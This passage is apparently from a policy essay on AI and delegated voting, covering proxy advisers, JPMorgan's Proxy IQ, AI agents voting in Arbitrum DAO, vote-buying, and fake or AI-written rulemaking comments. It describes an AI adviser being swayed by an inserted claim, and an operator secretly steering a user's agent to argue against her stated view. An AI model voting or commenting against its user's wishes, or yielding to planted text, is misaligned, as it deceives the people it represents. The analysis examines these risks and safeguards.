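The advisers' influence is hard to measure because they may recommend what investors already wanted. Hall's Free Systems essay cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might swing the vote by 20 percentage points. The law professors Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan put the effect at only 6 to 10 points in director elections, after allowing for other reasons investors might oppose a candidate.

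The economists Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen estimated that a negative recommendation from the proxy adviser ISS cut shareholder support for a company's executive pay plan by about 25 percentage points. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked harder at executive pay in companies whose shareholder returns fell below a cutoff. Companies just below the cutoff closely resembled those just above it but were more likely to get a negative recommendation, so comparing the two groups gives better evidence of ISS's influence than counting how often votes match its recommendations. The estimate covers only pay votes in companies near the cutoff.

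Some funds follow the advice automatically, letting the adviser's software fill in and submit their votes unless the manager steps in. John Matsusaka and Chong Shu studied the voting records of more than 14,000 mutual funds and found that a third of funds voted mechanically in 2021. About 22% followed ISS, 4% Glass Lewis and 6% the company's own management. The funds that followed ISS were in practice voting as a block, although any of them could have ended the arrangement.

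Companies have begun to seek automatic votes for their boards. In September 2025 SEC staff agreed not to object to an ExxonMobil plan that lets small shareholders leave a standing instruction to vote with the board. Automatic votes from shareholders who now don't vote could make a large difference. At Goldman Sachs in 2025, about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in bonuses for two executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote, according to Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*. If all those absent shares had automatically backed the board, opposition would have fallen from about a third to about a quarter, even with every other vote unchanged.

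### Official pressure on the advisers

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically Motivated Proxy Advisors". ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports that the order directed federal agencies to increase their oversight of proxy advisers and investigate them for breaches of competition and consumer law. In the order, Trump accused the advisers of advancing "radical politically-motivated agendas", especially on the environment and diversity. Florida and Texas had already launched lawsuits and investigations. In January 2026 Daly called the advisers an oligopoly that could influence companies "without having to buy a single share of stock".

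Glass Lewis announced that it would stop giving all its clients the same recommendation, because American and European investors increasingly disagree. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* describes a wider industry move from standard policies to ones tailored to each client.

The officials objected both to the concentration of the market and to the content of the firms' advice. The first objection is much stronger, because two firms with 90% of a market would be a problem whatever their politics. Objecting to the content of their advice in an order gives the firms a reason to recommend what the government likes. Tailored policies only partly address the concentration, since the same firm still does the research for all of them.

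### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

JPMorgan's asset management business had fully replaced outside advisers with an in-house system for its US votes by 1 April 2026, according to its head, Erdoes (2026), in *Letter to Shareholders*. An internal memo, quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, introduced the system, Proxy IQ, as "an AI-powered tool" that analyses the bank's own data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. It runs on Spectrum, the bank's investment platform. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proxy IQ also gives recommendations to portfolio managers.

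The system votes shares worth less than the $7 trillion that press reports often cite. That figure covers all of the business's client assets, including bonds and money market funds, which carry no votes at company meetings.

The bank has published more about the people involved in its voting than about the AI. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), committees of senior staff approve written rules each year. Some of these rules fix the vote in advance, and staff must record their reasons for departing from one. On other matters, such as executive pay and many social or environmental proposals, staff decide case by case. For US companies, they are allowed to read only in-house research. Outside firms still submit the votes, and may decide them for some index-tracking funds or where the bank has a conflict of interest, such as in votes on its own shares.

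Erdoes did not name the model behind Proxy IQ or describe its instructions, so outsiders cannot tell how often portfolio managers reject Proxy IQ's recommendations, or whether changing the system prompt would need a committee's approval. If the managers nearly always accept the recommendations, those recommendations determine the votes in practice, much as ISS's did for funds that followed them automatically.

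One useful safeguard in the guidelines is that each portfolio team may vote its clients' shares as it thinks best, even if another team votes the other way. But all the teams use the same in-house research on US companies, so a slant in that research could affect every team's vote.

Hall warns that such systems could replace the duopoly with another small group. He imagines three AI systems casting 80% of shareholder votes a few years from now, with companies and activists studying them and writing proposals to suit them. Hall tried this with the imitation of ISS he had built. It opposed a proposal that Disney report on its diversity efforts until he added a passage claiming that major investors supported the idea. If many funds relied on the same system, one such passage could win all their votes.

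### Letting investors choose

Pass-through voting lets investors in a fund decide how the fund votes their portion of its shares. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have all introduced versions of it. Investors generally choose from a short menu of voting policies, such as one that stresses environmental goals or one based on religious principles, rather than voting on each proposal.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) notes that only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot programme. Participation has since grown to more than half a million investors, over six times as many as before, in a programme that covers funds worth about $4 trillion (Vanguard 2026). That is still a small share of Vanguard's more than 50 million investors. Proxy advisers also wrote many of the voting policies investors can choose from, so an investor who takes her vote back from the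 fund manager may be giving it to an adviser such as ISS.

The 2025 paper proposes giving each investor an AI representative instead. The investor would answer multiple-choice and open questions, and perhaps sit for a long interview, then update her answers over time. A language model would use them to estimate how likely she is to support each proposal. The fund would weight these estimates by the size of each investment:

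$$v_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},\qquad S_k=\sum_i v_i\,\pi_i(x_i,p_k)$$

Here $s_i$ is the amount that investor $i$ has put into the fund, and $v_i$ is her share of its votes. $\pi_i(x_i,p_k)$ is the estimated chance that she would support proposal $p_k$, given her preferences $x_i$, and $S_k$ is the fund's estimated support for it. Investors would receive notice of each vote and the reasons for it, and could correct their representatives.

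The paper does not test how well this would work. It suggests doing so by asking investors how they would vote on real proposals and comparing their answers with the model's predictions. Its case rests on earlier studies in which models used people's previous votes to predict their votes on new policy statements. Some of the work it cites found that models predict the views of majority groups better than those of minorities.

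The paper does not specify how the fund would turn the estimates into votes, and the method determines how far a small change to the model can move the result. Suppose a fund has 10 million votes and the model gives every investor a 51% chance of supporting a proposal. If the fund splits its votes in proportion, it casts 5.1 million for and 4.9 million against. If it rounds each estimate to a yes or no, or follows the majority, it casts all 10 million in favour. If a change to the model then lowers every estimate to 49%, the margin moves by 400,000 votes under proportional voting and by 20 million under the other two methods.

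The simplest version of the proposal would also use the same model for everybody and vary only the information about each investor. The paper calls AI representatives "incorruptible", which seems too optimistic. They may be harder to bribe than the members of a small assembly of investors, one of the alternatives the paper considers, but a developer could alter all of them at once. The paper does recommend decentralised systems to prevent a small group from controlling the algorithms.

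### Several brands on one model

These records suggest several ways to limit a block vote: counting each person's vote separately, splitting a body's votes in proportion, disclosing who decides, letting people choose their adviser and capping any one adviser's share. Each would have to work when different brands use the same model. Suppose people delegate 20% of all votes, five companies each handle a fifth of those, and four of the five assistants run on the same developer's model. If a slant flips 5% of the votes it reaches, the margin formula $\Delta=2dsf$ gives a shift of 0.4 percentage points when one company slants its own assistant and 1.6 points when the developer slants the shared model.

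Counting votes individually would not reduce either figure. It helped in the Labour Party because hundreds of thousands of people marked their own ballots, whereas here the same model would mark most ballots. Individual counting would still let one user correct her vote without persuading everyone else.

Splitting each block's votes proportionally would help more. Under the old Labour rules, a few delegates changing their minds could move a union's million votes. A fund that votes all its shares with the majority of its investors' AI representatives has the same weakness. With proportional voting, a small slant in those representatives would shift only a small share of the votes. The slant would remain, however, and four brands that all split their votes fairly would still lean the same way.

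Disclosure could at least show which brands share a model. Each brand could be required to name its developer, the version it uses and everyone able to change it. American funds must publish their votes, which allowed Matsusaka and Shu to identify funds that copied an adviser. Agents voting in a secret ballot cannot publish individual votes, so outsiders would have less evidence. Ruth also couldn't tell from a label naming the model which way the model leans.

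If an operator wrote a slanted system prompt, she could switch to a competing brand, but having a choice of brands would protect her from the developer only if she happened to pick the fifth one. The menus for pass-through voting have a similar flaw when one adviser writes several of the policies. Even models from different developers might give similar advice if fund managers trained them all on ISS's past recommendations, a possibility that the columnist Matt Levine raised half-jokingly.

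A cap would have to apply to anyone who can change the votes, so the four brands' votes would count towards their operators' separate limits and also towards the developer's. In the example, a 25% cap on operators alone would allow the present arrangement, while the same cap on developers would forbid it. The right level depends on how large a shift $m$ in the margin the public is willing to risk:

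$$c=\frac{m}{2df}$$

Here $c$ is the largest share of delegated votes that one company may handle, and $d$ and $f$ mean the same as in the margin formula. With $d$ at 20% and $f$ at 5%, a cap of 25% keeps the shift to half a percentage point. If a company could flip every vote it handled, the cap would have to be 1.25%, and at least 80 developers would have to share the delegated votes. A cap is therefore realistic only against a slant too small to notice, and other safeguards would have to catch larger ones.

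Even a fairly strict cap may leave power concentrated. A 30% cap would permit all three systems in Hall's example, which would each have about 27% of shareholder votes, and any two of them could outvote everyone else. Caps also don't address models from different developers that independently lean the same way, as Barmettler found many did on Swiss political questions.

A cap would be easier to enforce in company votes, where there are records of who voted which shares. In a public election, regulators would need usage figures from the AI companies, and could not count people who ask for advice and mark their own ballots. They would also have to decide what happens when a popular assistant reaches the cap. Turning away new users seems fairer than cutting off existing ones just before an election, but it could push people towards worse assistants.

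The rule should probably treat operators differently if they run their own fixed copies of a model. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and they cannot alter copies already on other people's computers. Agents run by four operators with such copies would share any slant from the original training, but the developer could not change their votes the night before an election.

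## AI delegates in blockchain-based organisations

In June 2025 the members of Arbitrum, a DAO, cut the voting power of a pool of AI agents from 7,000,000 votes to 100,000. They did this within weeks of the pool's operator switching to agents without asking them. They have had much more difficulty dealing with another block of votes, which its operator sells to the highest bidder.

Arbitrum is a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and its DAO decides on software changes and spending from a shared treasury. Each ARB token carries one vote. Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* (2025) explains that holders can vote themselves or pass their votes to a delegate. Holders who delegate keep their tokens and can take the votes back. Many decisions go through Snapshot, a website for low-cost polls, while larger ones need a formal vote on the blockchain.

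There were around 240,000 delegates in March 2025, but most had very few votes. Event Horizon, the company that ran the pool, counted only about 280 voters who cast 1,000 votes or more, which required about $500 worth of tokens. Someone with fewer tokens has little reason to read a long proposal about software upgrades.

### A pool for small holders

Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) proposed giving these people a bigger say. The DAO would lend the pool 7,000,000 ARB from its treasury for a year, enough to make it about the 15th-largest delegate, and pay Event Horizon 200,000 ARB for its work. Anyone who passed a check against fake accounts could get a free voter pass, good for one vote inside the pool. The option that won the pool's vote would receive all 7,000,000 votes. The DAO agreed, and the loan began in September 2024.

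The pool therefore voted as a block, for whichever option won a vote among its members. Event Horizon presented this winner-takes-all rule as an incentive to take part, since each person has more influence when few others vote. The rule also makes the pool easy to capture, because seven people can direct all 7,000,000 votes if only 12 vote.

According to Event Horizon's mid-term report, an average of 10 to 15 voters took part in each proposal during the first six months. Then somebody used several identities to swing a pool vote, apparently as a prank, when total turnout was only about 30 votes.

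### The move to agents

The company responded by routing all votes through AI agents. Users spent under two minutes answering a few questions, and their agents then voted on every proposal until told otherwise. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote, read its reasons and order it to vote differently. Within two weeks, the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150.

Event Horizon also gave itself new powers to catch fake users. It could read every conversation between users and their agents, track where people connected from and freeze groups of agents that looked suspicious. It admitted that this centralised control but thought the trade-off fair, because access to the pool was "a free privilege and not a right". There is no evidence that it misused these powers. But an operator that can read users' preferences and freeze their agents could use fraud prevention as a pretext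 for silencing one side of a vote.

Its main argument for agents was that a thousand agents representing their users with 95% accuracy are clearly better than ten people representing themselves perfectly. This is right only if the errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 users favour a proposal by 520 to 480, but the agents share a slanted model and all 50 errors turn supporters' votes into votes against. The proposal then loses by 530 to 470, and the pool casts all 7,000,000 of its votes against the proposal instead of for it, which moves the DAO's margin by 14,000,000.

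The company gave the 95% as an illustration and did not report a measured figure. It planned to ask users after votes whether they agreed with their agents, and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Continued use is poor evidence of satisfaction, because an agent that votes indefinitely by default will keep voting for people who have forgotten about it.

### The vote on Event Horizon

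L2BEAT, a research group that also acts as a delegate, had supported the original loan because it was meant to bring in more people. In May 2025 it asked the DAO to reconsider. According to L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the pool was by then the 19th-largest delegate, almost entirely because of the borrowed tokens, and agents had never been part of the plan that members approved. After a week of discussion, members voted on Snapshot from 29 May to 5 June. Option A accepted the change and kept the loan as it was, option B accepted the change but cut the loan to 100,000 ARB, and option C ended the project.

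Most delegates who explained their votes in the forum chose B. They liked the experiment but wanted it to be too small to decide anything. Those who chose C thought B rewarded a company for changing its purpose before asking. SEEDGov, which voted for B, raised the more basic question of who controlled the agents, because 187 were now active but barely 18 people had taken part in a pool vote in December.

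The case for keeping the loan was mostly about quorum, the minimum vote needed for a decision to count, and had little to do with AI. The DAO often struggled to reach its quorum and was about to lower it from 5% to 4.5%, while Event Horizon's pool voted reliably. One delegate calculated that losing the pool's 7,000,000 votes would undo about a quarter of the benefit of the lower quorum, though he later changed his mind and backed B. Entropy, a firm that works for the DAO, agreed with the cut but abstained because it wanted a week's delay. Others asked for a middle option of 500,000 or 1,000,000 ARB.

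Event Horizon had already offered to make the pool abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool's block was likely to decide it. This would have made the pool safer, but it would have excluded users' votes when they were most likely to affect the result. The company would presumably also have judged which votes were contentious.

In the end the company supported L2BEAT's proposal, and so did its pool, with 189 votes for it, 25 for option A, three for option C and one abstention. The AI agents in the pool seem to have voted to give up most of their collective power, perhaps only because they had read the forum, where the operator and most delegates were recommending it. Outsiders could not tell how many of the 218 votes reflected an instruction from a person.

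Option B won the wider vote, in which more than 3% of the votable tokens were cast. According to forum posts by the DAO's delegates, the holders of the tokens then began returning 6,900,000 ARB to the treasury.

### What made the correction possible

Event Horizon announced its switch publicly, and anyone could see the pool's votes and size. The loan was also easy to end. The 2024 proposal had dropped the need for a formal vote on the blockchain, so a Snapshot poll was enough. The company never held the tokens. According to Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, a separate group called the MSS kept them, could force the pool to abstain, and had to return them if members asked. Without the MSS, members might have won a vote to end the loan and then had to rely on the company to return the tokens.

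Delegates disagreed about how much support a vote to cancel a project needed because no rule covered it, and the DAO adopted a rule a month later. Under Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO’s Procedures*, votes to modify or cancel a project must together exceed 3% of the votable tokens, unless the project's own terms say otherwise. The MSS closed in June 2025 and passed its duties to the Arbitrum Foundation, according to the *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2025).

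The DAO acted because the operator had changed the terms. None of the delegates showed that an agent had voted against its user's wishes, and they could hardly have done so, since only the user and the company could see an agent's reasons. If Event Horizon had kept its agents and quietly changed their instructions, the same public record would have shown a pool that voted regularly and had plenty of members.

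Public elections have only weaker versions of these safeguards. Ballots are secret, so a newspaper could not look up how one assistant's users had voted. Ruth can stop using an assistant whenever she likes, but voters cannot vote to withdraw it for everyone. Courts and election officials can act, but usually only after the count. In Tower Hamlets, the court had to void the whole election eleven months later.

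Arbitrum took back votes that belonged to its own treasury. A city that supplied residents with voting assistants could write a similar recall clause into the contract and cancel the service, but the votes would still belong to the residents. The DAO faced the same limit with LobbyFi, whose votes did not belong to the treasury.

### LobbyFi's market in votes

LobbyFi pays private token holders for the use of their votes and sells the combined votes as a block, one proposal at a time. Colebrander and Nave describe two ways to buy the block in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*. A buyer can pay a fixed price at once, or rival sides can bid in an auction, in which case the block abstains if the bids are too low. When somebody clearly stands to gain from a proposal, LobbyFi usually charges about 1% of the gain. Its team sets the prices and can refuse to sell votes on proposals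 it considers harmful.

In spring 2025 the DAO elected three members of a committee to oversee its new operating company. In *OpCo*, LobbyFi estimated that a seat was worth about 66 ETH (Ethereum's currency) in pay and bonuses over a year, and it offered the block of votes for 5 ETH. On those figures, a candidate would break even if buying the votes raised their chance of winning by about eight percentage points.

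A user called hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for votes in Arbitrum DAO and used them to back a candidate named Joseph Schiarizzi. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that the payment bought 19.3 million votes, more than well-known delegates such as L2BEAT had, attached to tokens worth about $6.5 million. The price was about a twentieth of a cent per vote. In another sale, 20.1 million votes went for less than $150.

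Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes and called vote-buying "underpriced and risky". He did not win a seat. A delegate's analysis in *DAO Discussion* found that the purchase lifted him into the top five of 12 candidates, so it could have won him a seat if the DAO had been filling five.

Few delegates wanted a ban. Some argued that holders would still be free to delegate to whomever they liked, and that private deals would replace a seller that at least publishes its prices. Others replied that members would stop trusting a committee whose seats were for sale. One delegate proposed capping the votes a single voter could give one candidate, for example at 10 million. Voters could easily evade the cap by splitting their tokens between accounts, because the DAO counts tokens without identifying their owners.

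The first formal change removed a restriction on candidates. The DAO had required candidates who voted in their own election to spread their votes fairly among enough candidates to fill every seat. A candidate could now get round this by sending money to a new account and buying LobbyFi's block of votes, which put honest rivals at a disadvantage. Entropy proposed dropping the rule, in the same package as the proposal on cancelling projects, and members passed it in July 2025 with 90.8% of the votes cast.

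The next purchase was more alarming because it was made in an election to the Security Council, a group of 12 that can change Arbitrum's software in an emergency if nine agree. blockful, a company that studies attacks on DAOs, stood as a candidate, bought LobbyFi's votes for about 1.4 ETH and announced what it had done. blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* presents this as a stress test, made after the Arbitrum Foundation had shown little interest in blockful's warnings, and says blockful would have resigned the seat. Entropy answered that blockful had created the emergency it now wanted to study. Delegates who had held back their votes used them to push blockful out of the top six, and it was not elected.

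For another council election in late 2025, AGV, the DAO's gaming investment programme, proposed a second vote if purchased votes had changed who won. Members would either confirm the winner or give the seat to the next candidate. This is a sensible remedy where the purchases are on record, and it doesn't require anyone to judge the buyer's motives, as Delaware's courts must. But it would miss private deals, and the proposal didn't stop a buyer from paying for votes in the second ballot too. LobbyFi had earlier planned to sell its votes in the ballot on Event Horizon for 2.5 ETH.

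An operator of AI agents could become a seller of this kind. Colebrander and Nave point out that Event Horizon's system technically allowed its block of votes to be sold, although this was not its purpose, and that a team of four ran it without formal control by the community. People who supply votes to LobbyFi or join a Dark DAO know that they are renting out their votes, but users of an AI agent might not know if its operator did this with theirs.

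### A personal agent for each member

An alternative to a pool is to let each member's agent cast that member's own votes. The NEAR Foundation, which supports another blockchain, described a plan in 2025 to do this and so address the low turnout common in DAOs. Its "digital twins" would learn members' political preferences and vote accordingly. The foundation planned to start with agents that only advise, then let some represent groups, and finally give each member an agent. People would still approve the most important decisions, such as large payments. The foundation's existing tool, Pulse, summarised community discussions and did not vote.

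Starting with advice gives members time to compare an agent's suggestions with their own votes. The middle stage seems the riskiest because an agent that represents a group casts a block vote, and no single member can say that it disobeyed an instruction.

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed MACI, explained in a 2025 essay why he would not put one AI model in charge of an institution. He thinks lasting institutions need credible neutrality, meaning that people can see for themselves that the rules favour nobody. The rules should be simple, seldom change, and not name particular people or outcomes. Everyone should be able to inspect them and check that they are followed. A language model meets none of these conditions. Training gives it preferences about people and outcomes, and publishing its weights does not reveal how it will behave. It is also very complicated, and its owner will want to replace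 it every few months. Buterin would rather keep the rules simple and let many AI systems compete under them.

In 2026 he applied this to voting. He argued that delegation leaves supporters with no influence once they have chosen a delegate, while voting on everything demands more attention than people have. A personal AI could vote for its owner based on the owner's writing, past conversations and direct instructions. If it was unsure about an important question, it would explain the issue and ask the owner.

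Buterin proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to let people show that they are entitled to vote without revealing who they are. For decisions that involve secrets, such as a dispute between members, he proposes that each person's AI read the evidence inside protected hardware, or through a method of computing on hidden data, and output only its judgement. The members would not see the evidence, and nobody else would see what their AIs know about them.

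This would protect members from one another and from outside buyers better than Event Horizon's readable chat logs did. It would do less to protect them from the developer. A personal AI has all the faults that Buterin finds in a central one, and his answer depends on members using different models. Hiding the agents' inputs also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that agents are voting differently for similar people.

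### From tokens to people

LobbyFi's prices are a poor guide to what votes would cost in public elections. ARB pays no dividends, so many holders lose nothing they care about by renting out its votes, and a seller can prove that the votes were delivered. Someone buying votes in a public election has to break the law thousands of times and trust people who vote in secret. Voters also can't copy the rescue in the Security Council election, where a few large delegates had millions of votes in reserve and could see that they were needed.

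Arbitrum was also unusually well placed to watch its operator, because a delegate with several million votes has good reason to spend months questioning a company about its turnout, as L2BEAT did. Ruth has only one vote, so she would need a newspaper, a party or a regulator to question the company for her.

Event Horizon's pool resembles a public election more than the surrounding DAO does, because each pass carried one vote regardless of how many tokens its owner had. That rule exposed the pool to fake members, which an electoral register would largely prevent. But while a register can show that 187 agents belong to 187 real people, it can't show how many of those people had any part in the votes, which was SEEDGov's question.

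## Petition signatures and rulemaking comments made by AI

Event Horizon tried to check that its agents belonged to different people, but US agencies that invite public comments on proposed rules seldom check who is writing, so almost anyone can comment under almost any name. Officials who handle petitions check signers much more strictly because they count signatures, whereas the law treats comments as arguments and gives no weight to their number.

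### Counting signatures and weighing comments

A petition succeeds when enough people sign it, and opponents cannot cancel out signatures as they can votes. In 2026, an initiative (a law that citizens propose and voters decide on) needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach California's ballot. California has about 23 million registered voters. If a tenth of them let one company's agents sign for them, and the company made a quarter of those agents sign a petition, it would have 575,000 signatures without asking anyone else to sign.

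Federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and consider the relevant points. If someone challenges a rule, the agency has to show that it answered every comment that raised a significant issue, as *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) explains. That document comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Petition signatures are counted, but the law does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments, as *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes, so a thousand copies of an objection need the same answer as one.

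This limits what an operator could achieve by steering comments. An operator could make its agents leave a strong objection out of every comment they write, which could keep the objection out of court, because courts often refuse to hear objections that nobody raised with the agency. But it takes only one other commenter to put the objection on the record, whereas an honest voter can correct only one vote.

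In practice, the number of comments still matters. The Federalist Society, introducing a panel on the subject, said that the public tends to see commenting as a vote, while regulators value comments only for technical information. Journalists report large totals as a measure of public feeling, and the politicians who oversee an agency see those reports. Some local regulators have elected officials on their boards, who may care about the totals even more.

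The total number of comments is also growing. Marcum and Paine found that the federal website Regulations.gov published an average of about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of proposals drew most of the comments.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster access. Arbel (2021) reported that New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

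The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. James said marketing companies lured people to websites "with freebies" and then used their identities (WBFO (2021)). Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of the companies paid $4.4 million, but that she found no evidence that the broadband firms directly knew of the fraud.

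A 19-year-old student who wanted to keep the net neutrality rules submitted another 7.7 million comments under invented names, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

Both sides therefore had millions of fake supporters, and nobody needed a language model to create them. The fakes probably did not change the FCC's decision, since its majority already favoured repeal. But they made the total useless as a guide to public opinion and put real people on the public record as supporting something they might have opposed.

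### Emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered charging manufacturers a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters, to encourage a switch to electric ones. The district's staff estimated the plan would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5.

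A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, linked the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

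The district's staff wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails, and only five replied. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that two confirmed they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Staff also found an email thanking the district's chief executive for opposing a rule his agency had written.

Three out of five is weak evidence of how many people knew nothing about the letters sent in their names. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because someone who finds a stranger's letter under her name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending it. The 172 people the district chose would have been enough to estimate the share to within about 8 percentage points if all of them had answered.

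It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive confirmed to Takemura that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages but denied using them in this campaign. He had earlier described contacting more than half a million people in the region. If about 4% of them agreed to send a message, that could produce 20,000 genuine emails.

People inside the agency told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink agreed, boasting that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide". But he was advertising his own work, and the board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge and, by Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the plan.

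A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area over a rule that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters for the Bay Area Council, a business group. Agency staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 during the campaign, though neither has said what the money was for. According to Takemura, ten people named as senders of comments against the Bay Area rules told the *San Francisco Chronicle* they had never sent them.

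### A box for 999,999 people

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment totals on Regulations.gov without writing extra comments. The form asked people who attached a file how many people or organisations it represented. Commenters could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the public total (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). When Marcum and Haddad tested this on a proposal with 310 comments, the count passed a million by the next day.

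The press relied on these totals. Reporters wrote that 500,000 people had commented on proposed changes to federal grant rules, but the site had published only about 164,000 comments. A maintenance order for one aircraft model shows 656,575 comments received and four published. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that someone inflated that number but can think of no other explanation. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, since some agencies publish one letter to represent thousands of identical copies.

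The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and relabelled the count six days later. It did not correct the old totals, so the test proposal still appears to have more than a million comments.

A small sample of FCC comments suggests that people were still writing most comments in ordinary rulemaking. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, rated 131 of 144 comments (91%) as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. One of the others, from a satellite company, seemed to combine human legal arguments with AI help on the more routine passages.

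These comments came mostly from companies and trade groups on technical subjects, where sending many letters would achieve little. The sample therefore provides almost no evidence about mass comment campaigns, in which organisers send an agency many identical or similar comments. Pangram can also make mistakes. The Institute had Claude write its post about the results, which gives some idea of how common AI writing help has become.

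### Forged, unread and steered comments

A comment can misrepresent the person named on it in three ways. It may be forged, meaning she never agreed to it. It may be unread, meaning she let a campaign write for her but never saw the letter. Or it may be steered, meaning she authorised an agent to comment for her and the agent's operator changed what it wrote.

The net neutrality campaign produced millions of forged comments. Some of the South Coast emails, however, may have been sent with the permission of people who never read them. A person who clicked a button marked "Stop the gas tax" and forgot about it would honestly tell the district months later that she knew nothing of any letter.

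Steering would be harder to spot. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that she would accept a fee on gas heaters if poorer households got a rebate, and asks it to comment for her. The assistant's operator, which has a deal with a heating company, makes it tell the board to drop the plan because the fee would ruin families. A duty of loyalty would forbid this, but most of the checks that agencies use would not detect it, because Ruth is a real person who lives in the district and chose to comment.

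| Check | Forged | Unread | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Stops simple programs | No | No |
| Identity check | Yes, if it needs more than personal details | No | No |
| Confirmation by the named person | Yes | Only if she reads the text | Only if she notices the change |
| Label for AI-written text | No | No | No |
| Grouping of duplicates | Limits the effect | Limits the effect | May reveal a pattern |

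A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. The Administrative Conference recommends that agencies consider using one, and Regulations.gov already uses one. A CAPTCHA would have slowed down the student who invented 7.7 million supporters. But a person can solve the puzzle and then paste in a forged letter, and capable AI agents can solve many of these puzzles themselves. A CAPTCHA that did stop agents would also block honest ones like Ruth's.

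An identity check would have caught the student's invented names but might have missed the marketing companies, which had real people's names and addresses. Catching them would require something they could not easily collect, such as a government login. Even a login would not catch a steered agent, because Ruth would have given the agent hers so that it could comment.

Confirmation works best before the agency accepts the comment. Britain's Parliament, for example, counts a signature on its petitions website only after the signer clicks a link in an email. But if Ruth's agent handles her email, it can click the link for her, so the agency would need to show her the full text through a channel the agent does not control. She might then notice that her comment opposes the fee, but she could easily miss a subtler change, such as a rebate that appears only in the last line.

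Labels for AI use describe how a comment was written, not whether the person named on it agrees with it. A careful letter that a blind user dictated and an AI tidied up might get a label, while a forgery typed by hand would not.

Software that groups duplicates suits comments because an agency has to answer each argument only once. AI makes grouping harder by wording the same argument in 20,000 ways. Agencies could respond by using AI to group comments by argument instead of wording. Grouping is also the only check in the table that compares many people's comments, so it might show that one operator's users all make the same odd argument. An analyst would still have to find out whether the users already agreed with it.

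### How petition rules treat an agent's signature

Petition rules make it much harder to sign for someone else. California requires voters to sign in their own hand and add their name and address. The person who collects the signatures must then declare under penalty of perjury that they saw each voter sign. County officials compare a sample of the signatures with voter registration records. Other states have similar rules, and Arizona expressly bars signing by proxy. None of these rules applied to the petition whose signers Elon Musk paid, because it had no legal force.

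In *Ni v. Slocum* (2011), a California court of appeal held that a voter did not satisfy the law when he signed an initiative petition by tracing his name on his phone's screen. The ruling suggests that a court would also reject a signature that an AI agent made for a voter.

An agent could not act as a circulator either, because it cannot witness a voter signing and swear to it. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the US Supreme Court struck down Colorado's rule that circulators must be registered voters, because it limited political speech too much. But the Court left in place the requirement that circulators sign a sworn statement with their name and address, so every sheet of signatures still needs a human who can be prosecuted for swearing falsely.

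These rules also help with messages that people never read. Each page of a California initiative petition carries an official title and summary, so the signer at least has a neutral description. An operator can't reword the petition for each user, as it could with a comment. But the operator can still influence which petitions Ruth hears about. If her assistant never mentions one that would regulate AI companies, she won't look for someone collecting signatures for it.

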